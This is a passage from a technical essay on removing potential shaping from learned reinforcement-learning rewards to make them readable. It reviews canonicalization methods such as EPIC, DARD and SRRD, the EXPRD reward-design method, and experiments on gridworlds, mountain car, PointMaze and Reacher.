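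Shehab and colleagues also tried a different notion of simplicity, in which the rewards at all time steps are combinations of as few features as possible. Minimising the number of features exactly is hard, so they minimise a convex substitute. They then moved the recovered reward to gridworlds with new walls or sticky squares and measured how well the resulting policy predicted optimal behaviour under the true reward. With new walls, the average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −1.252 for the recovered reward, −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for the better of two earlier methods. With sticky squares, the figures were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.278 respectively. The recovered reward therefore did nearly as well as the true one, in a test where the true reward consisted of only two features, one for home and one for water.

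### Designing a readable reward from the start

A designer who already knows the task can aim for readability directly, without a learned reward to clean up. Devidze, Radanovic, Kamalaruban and Singla proposed a method for this in 2021, called explicable reward design, and Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), develops it further. A teacher knows the original reward and the optimal policy, and wants to write a new reward from which an agent, or a human student, will learn faster. The new reward should also be sparse, which is used as a proxy for being easy to interpret.

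The aims of fast learning and interpretability conflict. Shaping with the optimal value function, which Ng and colleagues had already singled out, is ideal for fast learning, but it makes the reward nonzero nearly everywhere. Devidze, comparing design techniques, therefore marks potential shaping as informative but not interpretable.

In the corridor where the episode ends, this supposedly unreadable reward is the optimal advantage, which was the simplest under the absolute sparsity cost. The two sides disagree because they measure sparsity differently. Devidze counts the states in which any action has a non-zero reward, so the original scores 1 and the optimal advantage scores 2. Jenner and Gleave add up the sizes of the rewards, so the original scores 1 and the optimal advantage scores 0.38. Whether potential shaping makes a reward more readable depends on the potential and on what the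 reader finds hard.

Devidze's method, EXPRD, lets the teacher set a budget of B states that may carry rewards, in addition to the goal. It then looks for the most informative reward within that budget. To measure informativeness, it asks how far an agent would have to look ahead to see that an action is a mistake. For a horizon h, let δₕ(s, a) be the amount by which the optimal action beats action a when one counts only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps. Let δ*(s, a) be the same gap under the original reward with no limit on the horizon. The score adds up

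−max(0, δ*(s, a) − δₕ(s, a))

over several horizons, all states and all actions that aren't optimal. The highest possible score is 0, and shaping with the optimal value function reaches it, because the full gap is then visible at every horizon.

The new reward must also satisfy linear constraints, which guarantee that any policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the original reward. Once the teacher has picked the states, finding the best reward is a concave problem that standard software can solve. EXPRD picks the states one at a time, each time adding the one that raises the score most. Devidze proves that this greedy method achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible score, under fairly technical assumptions.

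One experiment used a 7×7 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for a single action at the goal and a 10% chance that a move goes wrong. A Q-learning agent learned the wrong behaviour from a handwritten reward for five states, which gave +1 for the right actions and −1 for the others. EXPRD fixed this using the same five states. When it also selected the states, three were enough for comparable performance.

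In another experiment, the agent moved along a line and had to pick up a key near one end before going to a goal at the other. The agent could not learn the task from the original reward. EXPRD divided the line into 20 segments, which gave 40 combinations of the agent's segment and whether it had the key, and placed rewards in five of them. The agent then learned the task. One of the largest rewards was for picking up the key, so a person reading the new reward could see this subgoal, which the original reward didn't show.

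In a later paper by Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the teacher redesigns the reward as the agent's policy improves, and can require it to be a small decision tree. Each version may be easy to read, but the reader has to follow a series of rewards instead of one.

Running EXPRD on a learned reward would produce a sparse reward to inspect, but its constraints preserve much less than potential shaping does. They preserve optimal behaviour in one environment with known dynamics, and if those dynamics change, the new and original rewards may have different optimal policies. Even in that environment, some policies that were optimal under the original reward may not be optimal under the new one, because EXPRD only requires that every policy optimal under the new reward was optimal before. The method also needs the optimal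 policy for the original reward, so the inspector would have to solve the task first. EXPRD suits a teacher who knows the goal and wants to explain it. Preprocessing is safer for someone trying to find out what goal a network has learned, because it preserves the ranking of all policies.

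## Experiments on rewards learned from data

A learned reward is a harder test of preprocessing than a simple reward with added shaping, because it may not be equivalent to any simple reward. In 2022, Jenner and Gleave also ran their search on rewards they had trained themselves, in the same gridworlds and in mountain car. They generated all the training data from a known ground truth, so they knew what a perfect result would be.

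### Gridworld rewards stayed noisy

Jenner and Gleave learned rewards for both Goal and Path using preference comparison and AIRL. For preference comparison, a program replaced the human judge and used the ground truth to decide which behaviour was better. AIRL learned a reward and a potential together from recordings of an expert policy. The learned reward was a table with a separate number for each transition. The search used the same cost functions and weights as in the tests with added shaping.

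The rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing. The goal square tended to stand out a little more than in the raw heatmaps, but Jenner and Gleave found neither version easy to understand. The AIRL rewards were even further from the ground truth, and potential shaping could not eliminate the difference.

A potential can remove only a small part of the random noise in a learned reward. On a 10×10 grid, the learned reward has 460 entries, 360 for moves between neighbouring squares and 100 for staying put. The potential has only 100, one for each square. If the reward entries have independent random errors of the same typical size, even the best potential removes on average only 100/460 of the total squared error, or about 22%, and leaves the rest in the heatmap.

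Under the ideal conditions that Kang examined, AIRL's score would differ from the true reward only by shaping, which the search could remove. But training normally stops before reaching those conditions, and an expert that nearly always takes the best action reveals little about the other actions. The heatmaps don't show which of these problems was the cause.

### Mountain car curves became simpler

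In mountain car, Jenner and Gleave used a small neural network for the reward. A simulated judge compared fragments of trajectories, following the usual model of preference data. In one experiment, the judge used the ground-truth reward. In the other, it used the ground truth shaped with a learned optimal value function. They meant this to imitate people, who may give credit for progress towards a goal even when the intended reward comes only at the end. With an exact value function, the shaped reward would be the optimal advantage, so this judge would resemble the regret-based judges studied by Knox and colleagues.

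The learned rewards were noisy along the five plotted expert episodes. Preprocessing made the curves much simpler, most of all when the preferences came from the shaped reward, but they were still noisy. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. The absolute and logarithmic versions gave almost the same curves, though the logarithmic one was perhaps slightly better. The mountain car plots include no AIRL rewards.

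We should expect some noise from a judge who makes random mistakes. If two fragments have nearly equal totals and the judge's reliability β is 1, it takes about 400 judgements of that pair to estimate the difference between their totals with a standard error of 0.1. A network can reduce the error by pooling evidence from similar fragments, but a table has less opportunity to do so.

### Does the remaining noise show real errors?

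Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the mountain car reward is "likely an accurate depiction of errors in the learned reward". Their evidence is that the search had removed shaping that they had added to the ground-truth reward. Their controls address some alternative explanations better than others.

A badly fitted potential is unlikely to explain the gridworld results. With a table for the potential and an absolute cost, the search can't get stuck in a local minimum, and it had removed a random potential from both Goal and Path. The mountain car controls are weaker evidence, because the search only partly removed the one potential that wasn't linear. The optimal value function isn't linear either, so some of what remained in the experiment with shaped preferences may still be shaping.

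Such a fit can be far off, as Gleave and colleagues found when they tested a related method. The method, a distance called NPEC, uses gradient descent to fit a potential network that brings one reward as close as possible to another. For two equivalent rewards in a task where an agent moves along a line, it gave a distance of 0.58 instead of the correct 0. But a small potential network usually varies smoothly, so a poor fit is more likely to leave broad bumps than jitter from one step to the next. Jenner and Gleave's explanation is therefore more plausible for the jitter than for the overall shape of the curve.

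Sampling too narrow a range of transitions would tend to make the plot look too clean. This was not a problem in the gridworlds, because the search used every possible transition. In mountain car, the search used the same kind of transitions as the plot, which came from the expert. Jenner and Gleave say that shaping probably can't remove the remaining noise, but that holds only for the fairly simple potentials that a small network can represent. Using the expert's value function under the learned reward as the potential could remove the noise from the plot, including the reward's errors, by moving it to transitions that the plot leaves out.

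A search can separate shaping from error more reliably if it can compare several actions from the same state, or several routes between the same two states. Shaping always changes the discounted total by the same amount for routes of equal length between those states, while random errors usually don't. The gridworld search had this information, but expert recordings contain little of it.

The training data can also be too narrow. When the reward is a table, training on one transition does not directly change the number for another. Transitions that rarely occur in the data may therefore keep roughly arbitrary numbers, yet they take up as much space in the heatmap as the rest. These errors come from missing data and are not evidence that the algorithm learned the wrong goal.

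The third possibility is that potential shaping is too small a class of changes. For example, the corridor's penalty for staying in state 1 makes no difference to an optimal agent there, but preprocessing can't remove it because it isn't potential shaping. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that a larger class might remove more of the noise, but would change the optimal policy in some other environment. They did not test a larger class. S′-redistribution would not have helped in mountain car, where each action has only one possible outcome. To help there, the class would have had to include changes that preserve the optimal policy but can alter the ranking of the other policies.

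Jenner and Gleave describe their hand-designed rewards as having "shaping and/or noise added", but their plots show only added shaping. Plots with known noise would have shown whether the search leaves that noise in place. Since the ground truth was available, they could also have subtracted it from each learned reward and fitted a potential to the difference. In a gridworld, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with 100 unknowns, and whatever remains after the fit is error that no potential can explain.

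The gridworld evidence is good enough to conclude that most of the remaining noise is not shaping. The same is likely in mountain car, but less certain. Jenner and Gleave go further and suggest that reward learning algorithms often converge to something quite different from what the user intended. Their experiments cannot confirm this because they do not distinguish between learning the wrong goal and having too little data.

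### PointMaze: measuring what is left

Gleave and colleagues had already compared learned rewards with a known ground truth in 2020, after removing shaping and differences of scale. Their task, PointMaze, is a physics simulation in which an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. They trained four reward networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units:

- Regression fitted the network directly to the true reward of each transition, using 10 million time steps.
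- Preference comparison used fragments of five steps, for 5 million time steps in total.
- Two versions of AIRL learned from 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations. In one the reward depended only on the state, and in the other on the state and the action.

To compute the EPIC distance, they put both rewards into canonical form and took the correlation ρ between them over a sample of transitions. The distance is

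D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

so it is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. The next table uses transitions from an agent that acts at random, and converts each distance back into a correlation. It also gives the true return of new agents trained from scratch on each reward, averaged over nine runs. The new maze has its wall in a different position.

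| Reward | EPIC distance | Correlation | Return in the training maze | Return in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.0001 | 1.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.0358 | 0.997 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.0687 | 0.991 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.35 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | −0.20 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Once shaping is removed, the reward learned by the state-and-action version of AIRL tends to be slightly lower where the true reward is higher. A heatmap of a reward like this would look wrong because the reward is wrong, and a better potential would not help. The rewards learned by regression and from preferences came close to the ground truth, which shows that a learned reward can have very little error left after canonicalization.

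The agents AIRL trained alongside its rewards performed well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so anyone judging the two rewards by watching those agents would have approved of them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those agents took but failed on other transitions that a new agent tries while learning. This fits the gridworld results, where the AIRL heatmaps covered every transition and looked worst.

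This is not a fair comparison of the learning methods. Regression and preference comparison received fresh labels throughout training, on the same kind of transitions used to compute the distance, while AIRL saw only expert demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues tuned the settings of the first two methods but mostly kept the defaults for AIRL. They favoured AIRL in one respect, by training each version five times and keeping the run with the highest true return, but it still came last. The large differences between the rewards were useful for their aim, which was to test the distance.

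The returns also depend on how easy a reward is to learn from. In the new maze, agents trained on the preference reward did better than agents trained on the ground truth, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The preference reward can't specify the task better than the ground truth does, so it must have been easier to learn from.

PointMaze is weaker evidence about removing shaping than it first appears. When Wulfe and colleagues (2022) reran the regression experiment, the learned reward contained little shaping to begin with because they had fitted it to an unshaped reward. Its distance from the ground truth was 0.007 without canonicalization and 0.015 with EPIC. They could not exactly reproduce the earlier returns and did not rerun AIRL.

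### Learned rewards that contained shaping

For their main experiments, Wulfe and colleagues therefore added shaping to the ground-truth rewards by also rewarding progress towards the goal, then fitted reward networks to the results. The two tasks were the bouncing-balls simulation and Reacher, which involves moving a simulated robot arm to a target. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the researchers collected 2 million training transitions for the first task and 4 million for the second. The distances below are averages over five complete runs, again measured on transitions from random actions.

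| Task and learned reward | Distance before removal | With EPIC | With DARD | True return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, regression | 0.642 | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, preferences | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.371 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.370 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

All four rewards look far from the ground truth in the raw numbers, but DARD shows that most of the difference was shaping. This is the clearest evidence that removal can work on a reward learned by a network. It is unclear where the shaping in the preference rewards came from, because the paper says in one place that the preference labels came from the ground-truth return and in another that all learned rewards were fitted to the shaped version.

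EPIC failed on the bouncing balls, where it slightly increased the distances, because it relies on impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues confirmed this by training another regression network on randomly combined states, like those EPIC uses. The EPIC distance then fell to 0.014 for the bouncing balls and 0.027 for Reacher. A poor removal method can therefore make a good learned reward look bad, so inspectors need to consider the method before blaming the reward.

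In Reacher, the two learned rewards were almost equally close to the ground truth under DARD, but the agent trained on the reward learned from preferences earned less than half the return of the other agent. The amount of error left after shaping is removed is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do, since a small error in one place may do more harm than a larger one elsewhere.

### Telling agents apart by their rewards

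In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues tested canonicalization on rewards inferred from behaviour, without using a ground truth. They created agents with different policies, recorded several sets of trajectories for each agent, and inferred a reward from each set. They then used k-nearest-neighbours classification to try to identify which agent a reward came from. This method finds the most similar rewards among those with known agents and chooses the most common agent among them.

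Two rewards inferred from the same agent may look unrelated if their shaping differs, so removing the shaping should make them easier to match. The researchers used hand-written rewards and rewards inferred with AIRL, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and PTIRL. The data came from seven domains, including the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge, robot manipulation tasks (Robomimic) and hospital records (MIMIC-IV). For each classification, they used 70% of the rewards as known examples and the rest as the test, and they repeated the experiment 200 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the program compared the raw rewards and then when it compared their SRRD forms.

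| Domain | Hand-written | Maximum entropy | AIRL | PTIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 69.8 → 75.8 | 57.4 → 70.0 | 82.3 → 86.2 | 82.2 → 86.0 |
| Bouncing balls | 46.5 → 55.2 | 39.7 → 49.9 | 41.2 → 56.3 | 70.3 → 72.4 |
| Drone combat | 67.1 → 73.9 | 70.3 → 76.7 | 90.1 → 93.8 | 52.5 → 78.3 |
| StarCraft II | 65.5 → 76.5 | 72.3 → 74.8 | 75.1 → 77.0 | 77.2 → 79.8 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 66.4 → 73.5 | 67.8 → 71.2 | 68.2 → 72.3 | 68.2 → 70.2 |
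| Robomimic | 78.2 → 82.4 | 82.3 → 89.8 | 85.9 → 91.8 | 80.3 → 84.2 |
| MIMIC-IV | 53.5 → 59.2 | 57.8 → 60.2 | 56.5 → 63.3 | 58.9 → 60.9 |

SRRD improved accuracy in all 28 cases, and each improvement was statistically significant. For the inferred rewards, the median gain was 3.9 percentage points and the largest was 25.8 points, for PTIRL rewards in drone combat. SRRD usually beat EPIC and DARD too, though one or the other did better in five of the 21 cases with inferred rewards. DARD was worse than no canonicalization in three of those cases, including maximum-entropy rewards in Robomimic, where its accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 82.3% for the raw rewards.

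Nyanhongo and colleagues found that SRRD's lead over EPIC and DARD was generally larger for hand-written rewards than for inferred ones. They attribute this to the potential shaping they added to the hand-written rewards, whereas inferred rewards may contain other distortions that SRRD does not remove. This is plausible, but they seem to mention adding shaping only for the gridworld, bouncing balls and hospital records. The largest gain over raw hand-written rewards was in StarCraft II, where they used the game's own score.

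Classification may have improved for reasons other than the removal of shaping. SRRD compares each reward with the average reward of nearby and typical transitions, which could make rewards easier to match in other ways. The program could also use the discount factor that worked best on the known examples, a setting that has no effect when it compares raw rewards.

Inferred rewards can be wrong even when accuracy is high, because an algorithm that makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain agent produces rewards that are easy to match. AIRL rewards did well here, with 93.8% accuracy in drone combat, although AIRL had produced badly wrong rewards in PointMaze. For someone reading a heatmap, the experiment is mainly evidence that canonicalization removes some variation unrelated to the agent.

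### No tests on large reward networks

The experiments on preprocessing learned rewards date from 2022 and used tables and small networks. No later study appears to have repeated them on a larger reward network, such as those developers use to train language models. In their 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues still listed interpreting reward models as a direction for future research.

Work on large reward models has started from their internal activations instead. *reward-lens* (2026) introduces a software library for this and applies it to two openly available reward models for language. Such a model computes its score r from a list of internal activations h:

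r = w · h + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The library applies the same weights to activations from earlier layers to show how the score develops. It can also split the score into contributions from different parts of the network.

These contributions add up to the raw score, so they include the offset for each prompt. To see why the model scores one answer higher than another for the same prompt, an inspector could subtract the second answer's contributions from the first's. This cancels the offset's total effect on the score but does not identify the reward for each token.

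## How accurate the removal is when only samples are available

In an environment too large to list, plotting a canonical form requires estimating the averages in its formula from a sample. The size of the error depends mostly on whether the reward can be evaluated on any transition or only on recorded ones.

A reward network can be evaluated on any input, so Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC by drawing one batch of states and actions and using it in every average. Shaping then cancels exactly, even with a batch of ten states, because the batch is itself a distribution over states and EPIC allows any such distribution. A different batch gives a reward that looks different but is equivalent. Drawing a new batch for every transition would lose the exact cancellation, because the errors would no longer have the form of potential shaping.

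But most pairs of states in such a batch are impossible transitions, for which the network's outputs may be arbitrary. If those pairs are left out, or if only a list of recorded rewards is available, the averages are missing terms.

### Missing rewards leave part of the potential behind

Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps in an example with eight states and one action. Every transition had a reward of 1 plus shaping from a random potential between −20 and 20, with γ = 0.5. The correct EPIC value is always 0, and they estimated it for the move from state 1 to state 2 in 1,000 simulations. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. The average stayed near 0, but that doesn't help someone who plots one reward, because they see only one estimate.

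If the potentials are uniform over their range, the raw shaped reward has a standard deviation of about 12.9. With 77% of the transitions missing, more than half of that spread remained after the removal.

The estimate adds up the recorded rewards for leaving a state but divides by the number of transitions in a complete set. If the sample contains a share v of the transitions out of s, the average cancels only that share of Φ(s), and the rest stays in the plot. A heatmap would show little of the arbitrary potential around well-covered squares and more of it around the others.

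The next table shows how bad this can be in the corridor with the misleading potential. It gives EPIC's output with all nine pairs of states, and then with only the six possible transitions. The fourth column divides each state's sum by three, as if nothing were missing, and the last column divides it by the number of recorded transitions.

| Transition | Shaped reward | EPIC, all nine pairs | Six transitions, divided by three | Six transitions, divided by the number recorded |
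|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1→2 | −4.5 | 0.20 | −2.15 | −1.35 |
| 2→1 | 5 | −0.43 | 2.92 | 2.29 |
| 2→2 | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 2→3 | −3 | 0.57 | −3.43 | −2.78 |
| 3→3 | 1 | −0.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 |

The last two columns are as misleading as before, with retreating still looking best and entering the goal still looking worst. Dividing by the right number doesn't fix this, because EPIC relies on averaging over the same next states for every state. Here the average for state 1 covers states 1 and 2, while the average for state 3 covers only state 3, so the two averages contain different potentials. The task is unchanged, because EPIC still adds only potential shaping and a constant, and going right still beats waiting by 0.1.

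DARD and SRRD average over next states that actually follow each state, and both varied less than EPIC in the eight-state test. Nyanhongo and colleagues then compared the formulas on 20×20 grids, in a gridworld and in the bouncing-balls task. They sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it, using between 1 and 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, and measured the distance between the two samples, which should be 0. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, SRRD approached 0 with the fewest samples, and DARD usually came second. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than comparing the raw rewards.

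Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove upper limits on the shaping left behind, relative to the size of the reward, and SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's. The proof is less favourable to SRRD than this sounds. It divides the leftover by the number of terms in the formula times the largest reward, so a longer formula gets a lower score for the same leftover. With the largest potential written as M, the leftovers in the worst case are at most

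- EPIC: (1 + γ)M
- DARD: (γ + γ²)M
- SRRD: (γ² + γ³)M

At γ = 0.7, the value in the grid tests, these are 1.70M, 1.19M and 0.83M. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, they are 1.99M, 1.97M and 1.95M, so SRRD's guaranteed advantage almost disappears. SRRD may still do better on a typical reward, because its leftover averages potentials over several states, which makes it vary less. On a heatmap, this leftover would look like a blurred version of the potential, which a reader could mistake for a real trend across the map.

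### Guessing the missing rewards

One could also predict the missing rewards, as Nyanhongo and colleagues did with a regression fitted to the recorded ones. This helped when the reward was a polynomial in the state's coordinates, but it made the distances worse than leaving the gaps unfilled when the rewards were random or followed sine waves. Linear regression worked better than decision trees or neural networks, perhaps because the recorded transitions were too similar to train a more flexible model. Querying a reward network on impossible transitions is a similar guess, and there is little reason to trust it more.

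### A learned reward with every possible move available

The test closest to inspecting a learned reward used a 15×15 gridworld and a reward that AIRL had inferred from an agent that mostly moved diagonally. Nyanhongo and colleagues took two samples of this reward with different shaping and used SRRD to measure the distance between them. The distance ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the samples. EPIC and DARD gave distances of 0.63 to 0.70.

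Nyanhongo and colleagues judge these figures against a benchmark of 0.58, which is SRRD's result when the samples contain every feasible transition. But the two rewards are equivalent, so the correct distance is 0. A distance of 0.58 means a correlation of only 0.33 between two canonical forms that should be identical. Someone who plotted both would probably take them for different rewards. Sampling more feasible transitions would not help, because SRRD also needs rewards for moves that the agent can't make.

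The divergence-free form doesn't have this problem. It is the smallest equivalent reward on a given list of transitions, and shaping the input doesn't change the set of equivalent rewards. Two shaped copies of a reward therefore give the same result on any shared list, however short. On this grid, computing the form would mean solving a linear system with 225 unknowns.

If the list is very short, the method makes the opposite error and removes too much. When a recording never visits the same state twice, the plot will be blank whatever the task. This can happen when preprocessing uses only an expert's recordings.

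### When the reward also contains noise

Nyanhongo and colleagues also added random noise to a shaped reward. Without noise, SRRD came closest to the correct distance of 0, followed by DARD, EPIC and the raw comparison. The gaps shrank as the noise grew, and all four gave about the same distance once the noise ranged up to five times the largest shaped reward.

A defender of canonicalization could reasonably reply that the last result doesn't count against the formulas. Noise on that scale has a standard deviation almost three times the largest shaped reward, so the two rewards are different, and even perfect removal of the shaping would leave a plot of noise. Still, the result shows that when canonicalization barely changes a distance, the reward may contain a lot of shaping hidden by the noise.

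Averaging over a few transitions also spreads an error in one reward to nearby moves. Suppose a sample contains four moves out of a square, and the network's output for one of them is too high by 1. Subtracting the average reward for leaving the square reduces that error to 0.75 but makes the other three moves too low by 0.25. Moves into the square become too high by 0.25γ.

### What a correlation with regret measures

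Skalse and colleagues found that VAL tracked regret (the return lost by optimising one reward instead of the other) better than DARD and EPIC did in random environments. Those comparisons involved no sampling error.

The correlations also depend on how one measures the distance after canonicalization. Using absolute values instead of squares raises VAL's correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. With one combination of measures, EPIC's correlation falls from 0.778 to 0.052. VAL still did better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations.

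A high correlation means that the distance is a good warning sign when somebody plans to train an agent on one reward in place of another, but it has almost nothing to do with readability. If the values in the VAL form of every reward were shuffled across transitions, using the same shuffle each time, the distances would not change and the correlation would still be 0.856, but every heatmap would be unreadable.

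### Reacher: an equivalent reward that seemed far away

VAL needs a value function, and in a large environment a network has to estimate it. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm with 11 continuous state dimensions. They compared the true reward with four others on a scale where 0 means equivalent, about 1.41 means unrelated and 2 means opposite.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
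|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A second, less important target added | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0 and came out too high, and the last should be 2 and came out too low. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always increases the estimated distance because the estimate adds up absolute values, but this doesn't explain the second error. Independent noise in the two canonical forms would explain both, since it makes any two rewards look less related than they are. If the noise was equally large in both forms, a correlation of 0.60 means that about 40% of the variation in each was noise.

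This inaccuracy may be acceptable for ranking candidate rewards, as Skalse and colleagues argue, but it is a serious problem for plots because two equivalent rewards would look clearly different. Reacher is deterministic, so an error in the estimated values acts as another potential. The plotted reward would still define the right task but would contain unwanted shaping.

### Fitted potentials can miss by a wide margin

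Preprocessing avoids these averages by fitting a potential directly, but the fit can fail too. The best-documented case is Gleave and colleagues' NPEC, which measured a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards in the PointMass task, when the distance should be 0. One reward was 1 near the middle of the line, and the other was a shaped version of it. NPEC divides the mismatch left after fitting by the size of the smallest reward equivalent to the target, so the mismatch was more than half that size.

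The fit was also slow. Gleave and colleagues say in their main text that the full set of comparisons took 31 hours, but their table of running times gives 29,769 seconds (a little over eight hours) for 25 comparisons. Even the lower figure is twice the time they needed to train agents on the rewards. A quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds. The running time matters less to someone preparing one plot, since a single comparison took about 20 or 75 minutes, depending on which total is right.

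Reliability is the bigger worry, because NPEC's gradient descent converged dependably only if the scale and the constant started near their best values, and its 95% confidence intervals were up to 0.32 wide, compared with 0.006 for EPIC. In two tasks with simulated running robots, many of the distances exceeded 1, which is impossible for a correct fit. NPEC gave sensible results in a small gridworld, where an exact calculation replaced gradient descent.

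Jenner and Gleave's search is easier because it doesn't have to match a second reward or find a scale. But the user can't tell from a cluttered plot whether the reward is complicated or the fit is poor. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest loss would catch some poor fits.

Fitted potentials are also sensitive to the choice of transitions. In PointMaze, the NPEC distance between the reward learned from preferences and the ground truth was 0.0085 on transitions from random behaviour and 1.33 on transitions from an expert. The corresponding EPIC distances were 0.069 and 0.100. This is a reason to be cautious about the mountain car plots, for which Jenner and Gleave fitted their potentials to expert behaviour.

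### Mirage: a false goal outside the sample

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to get a misleadingly low distance from EPIC, their own measure. Mirage equals the true PointMaze reward almost everywhere, but it is higher near a "mirage" state on the far side of the wall than at the real goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that state, and the expert has no reason to go there. The table shows Mirage's EPIC distance to the true reward under several coverage distributions, with two good learned rewards for comparison.

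| Source of the transitions | Regression | Preferences | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| Random behaviour in a tiny area without the goal | 0.705 | 0.463 | 0.00003 |
| States and next states drawn independently | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.00006 |

Mirage looks better than either learned reward on random or expert transitions, but new agents trained on it earned −30.4, far less than agents trained on either learned reward. The problem shows up only on transitions from the mixture, which has a 5% chance at each step of switching between the expert and random actions. The expert therefore often gets the agent past the wall, and the random actions then take it off the route.

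No canonicalization could have caught the false goal, because it is an error in the reward and is missing from the sample. A graph of the reward along expert episodes would look perfect. A heatmap of the whole maze would show a spot brighter than the true goal. Someone with access to the network can draw that heatmap without any recordings.

The tiny area causes the opposite mistake, making the regression reward look unrelated to the true reward even though it is nearly perfect across the whole maze. The true reward probably varies so little there that small errors dominate the comparison. A heatmap that zooms in on such an area and stretches its colour scale would make a good reward look like noise.

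### Choosing a coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and their bound on regret makes this advice more precise. The bound grows with the EPIC distance times a number K. K is small only if the sample includes every transition made by the best policy for the learned reward and the best policy for the true one, at frequencies not much lower than theirs. An agent that is optimal under Mirage spends its time at the false goal, so with random coverage K is enormous and the bound is useless.

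A sample for inspection should therefore include behaviour that the learned reward encourages. The obvious way to get this is to train an agent on the reward and add its recordings. This uses the computation that people hoped to save, and the training may fail, but a partly trained agent may still find places that the reward overvalues. Mixing in random actions takes less computation and exposed Mirage, though it would be less likely to find a false goal far from any expert's route.

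Broad coverage should still exclude impossible transitions. On a 10×10 grid with four directions and the option of staying put, equal weight on every conceivable transition guarantees only that K is at most 50,000, while equal weight on just the 460 possible ones lowers that bound to 460.

The number of episodes is a poor guide to coverage. In the 15×15 gridworld, 100 episodes of random behaviour covered 43% of the feasible transitions, while 100 episodes of a policy that favoured the top of the grid covered 14%. It is better to count how many of each state's possible moves the sample contains and to mark the poorly covered states on the plot.

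A direct test for leftover shaping, which also needs no ground truth, is to add a large random potential to the learned reward, rerun the whole procedure on the same transitions and compare the two plots. The two inputs are equivalent, so any difference beyond a constant comes from the removal method. The test can't reveal a false goal like Mirage's if no sampled transition reaches it, because the goal would be missing from both plots.

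## What stays misleading after the shaping is removed

If a removal method works perfectly, on a reward with little noise and a sample with no gaps, the plot shows a simple reward with the same optimal policies as the learned one. A reader can still be wrong about which agent the reward will produce and why the network gives the scores it does.

### Equivalent rewards can train different agents

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about optimal policies, but training stops after a limited number of steps, and the policy it has reached by then depends partly on the shaping.

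Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out the effect for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Consider one Q-learning agent that receives shaped rewards, and a second that receives the unshaped rewards but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each correction the first agent makes to its Q-values. The second agent's higher Q-values add the same amount to its corrections, because max Q(s′, ·) is higher by Φ(s′) and Q(s, a) is higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections, so their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, and the usual ways of choosing actions depend only on differences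 between the actions' Q-values, so the two agents behave identically.

A potential hidden in a learned reward acts like a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. In the corridor, training on the reward with the misleading potential (0, −5, −10) is like training on the original reward with an initial guess of −10 for the goal.

Suppose an agent's Q-values are all 0 before training. It starts each episode in state 2 and always takes the action with the highest Q-value, breaking ties at random. Under the shaped reward, staying earns 0.5 and going left earns 5, so either move gets a positive Q-value the first time the agent tries it. Going right earns −3 and gets a negative Q-value, so the agent goes right at most once, however long training lasts. Under the original reward, the same agent wanders until it reaches the goal, and from then on it always goes right. If a method removed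 the shaping perfectly, a plot of the resulting reward would show one bright transition, into state 3, but the agent trained on the shaped reward would avoid that transition.

Occasional random moves would eventually correct the Q-values in a corridor this small, but in larger tasks the delay can be severe. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent whose Q-values start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find a goal. With optimistic starting values and deterministic moves, the time is only polynomial.

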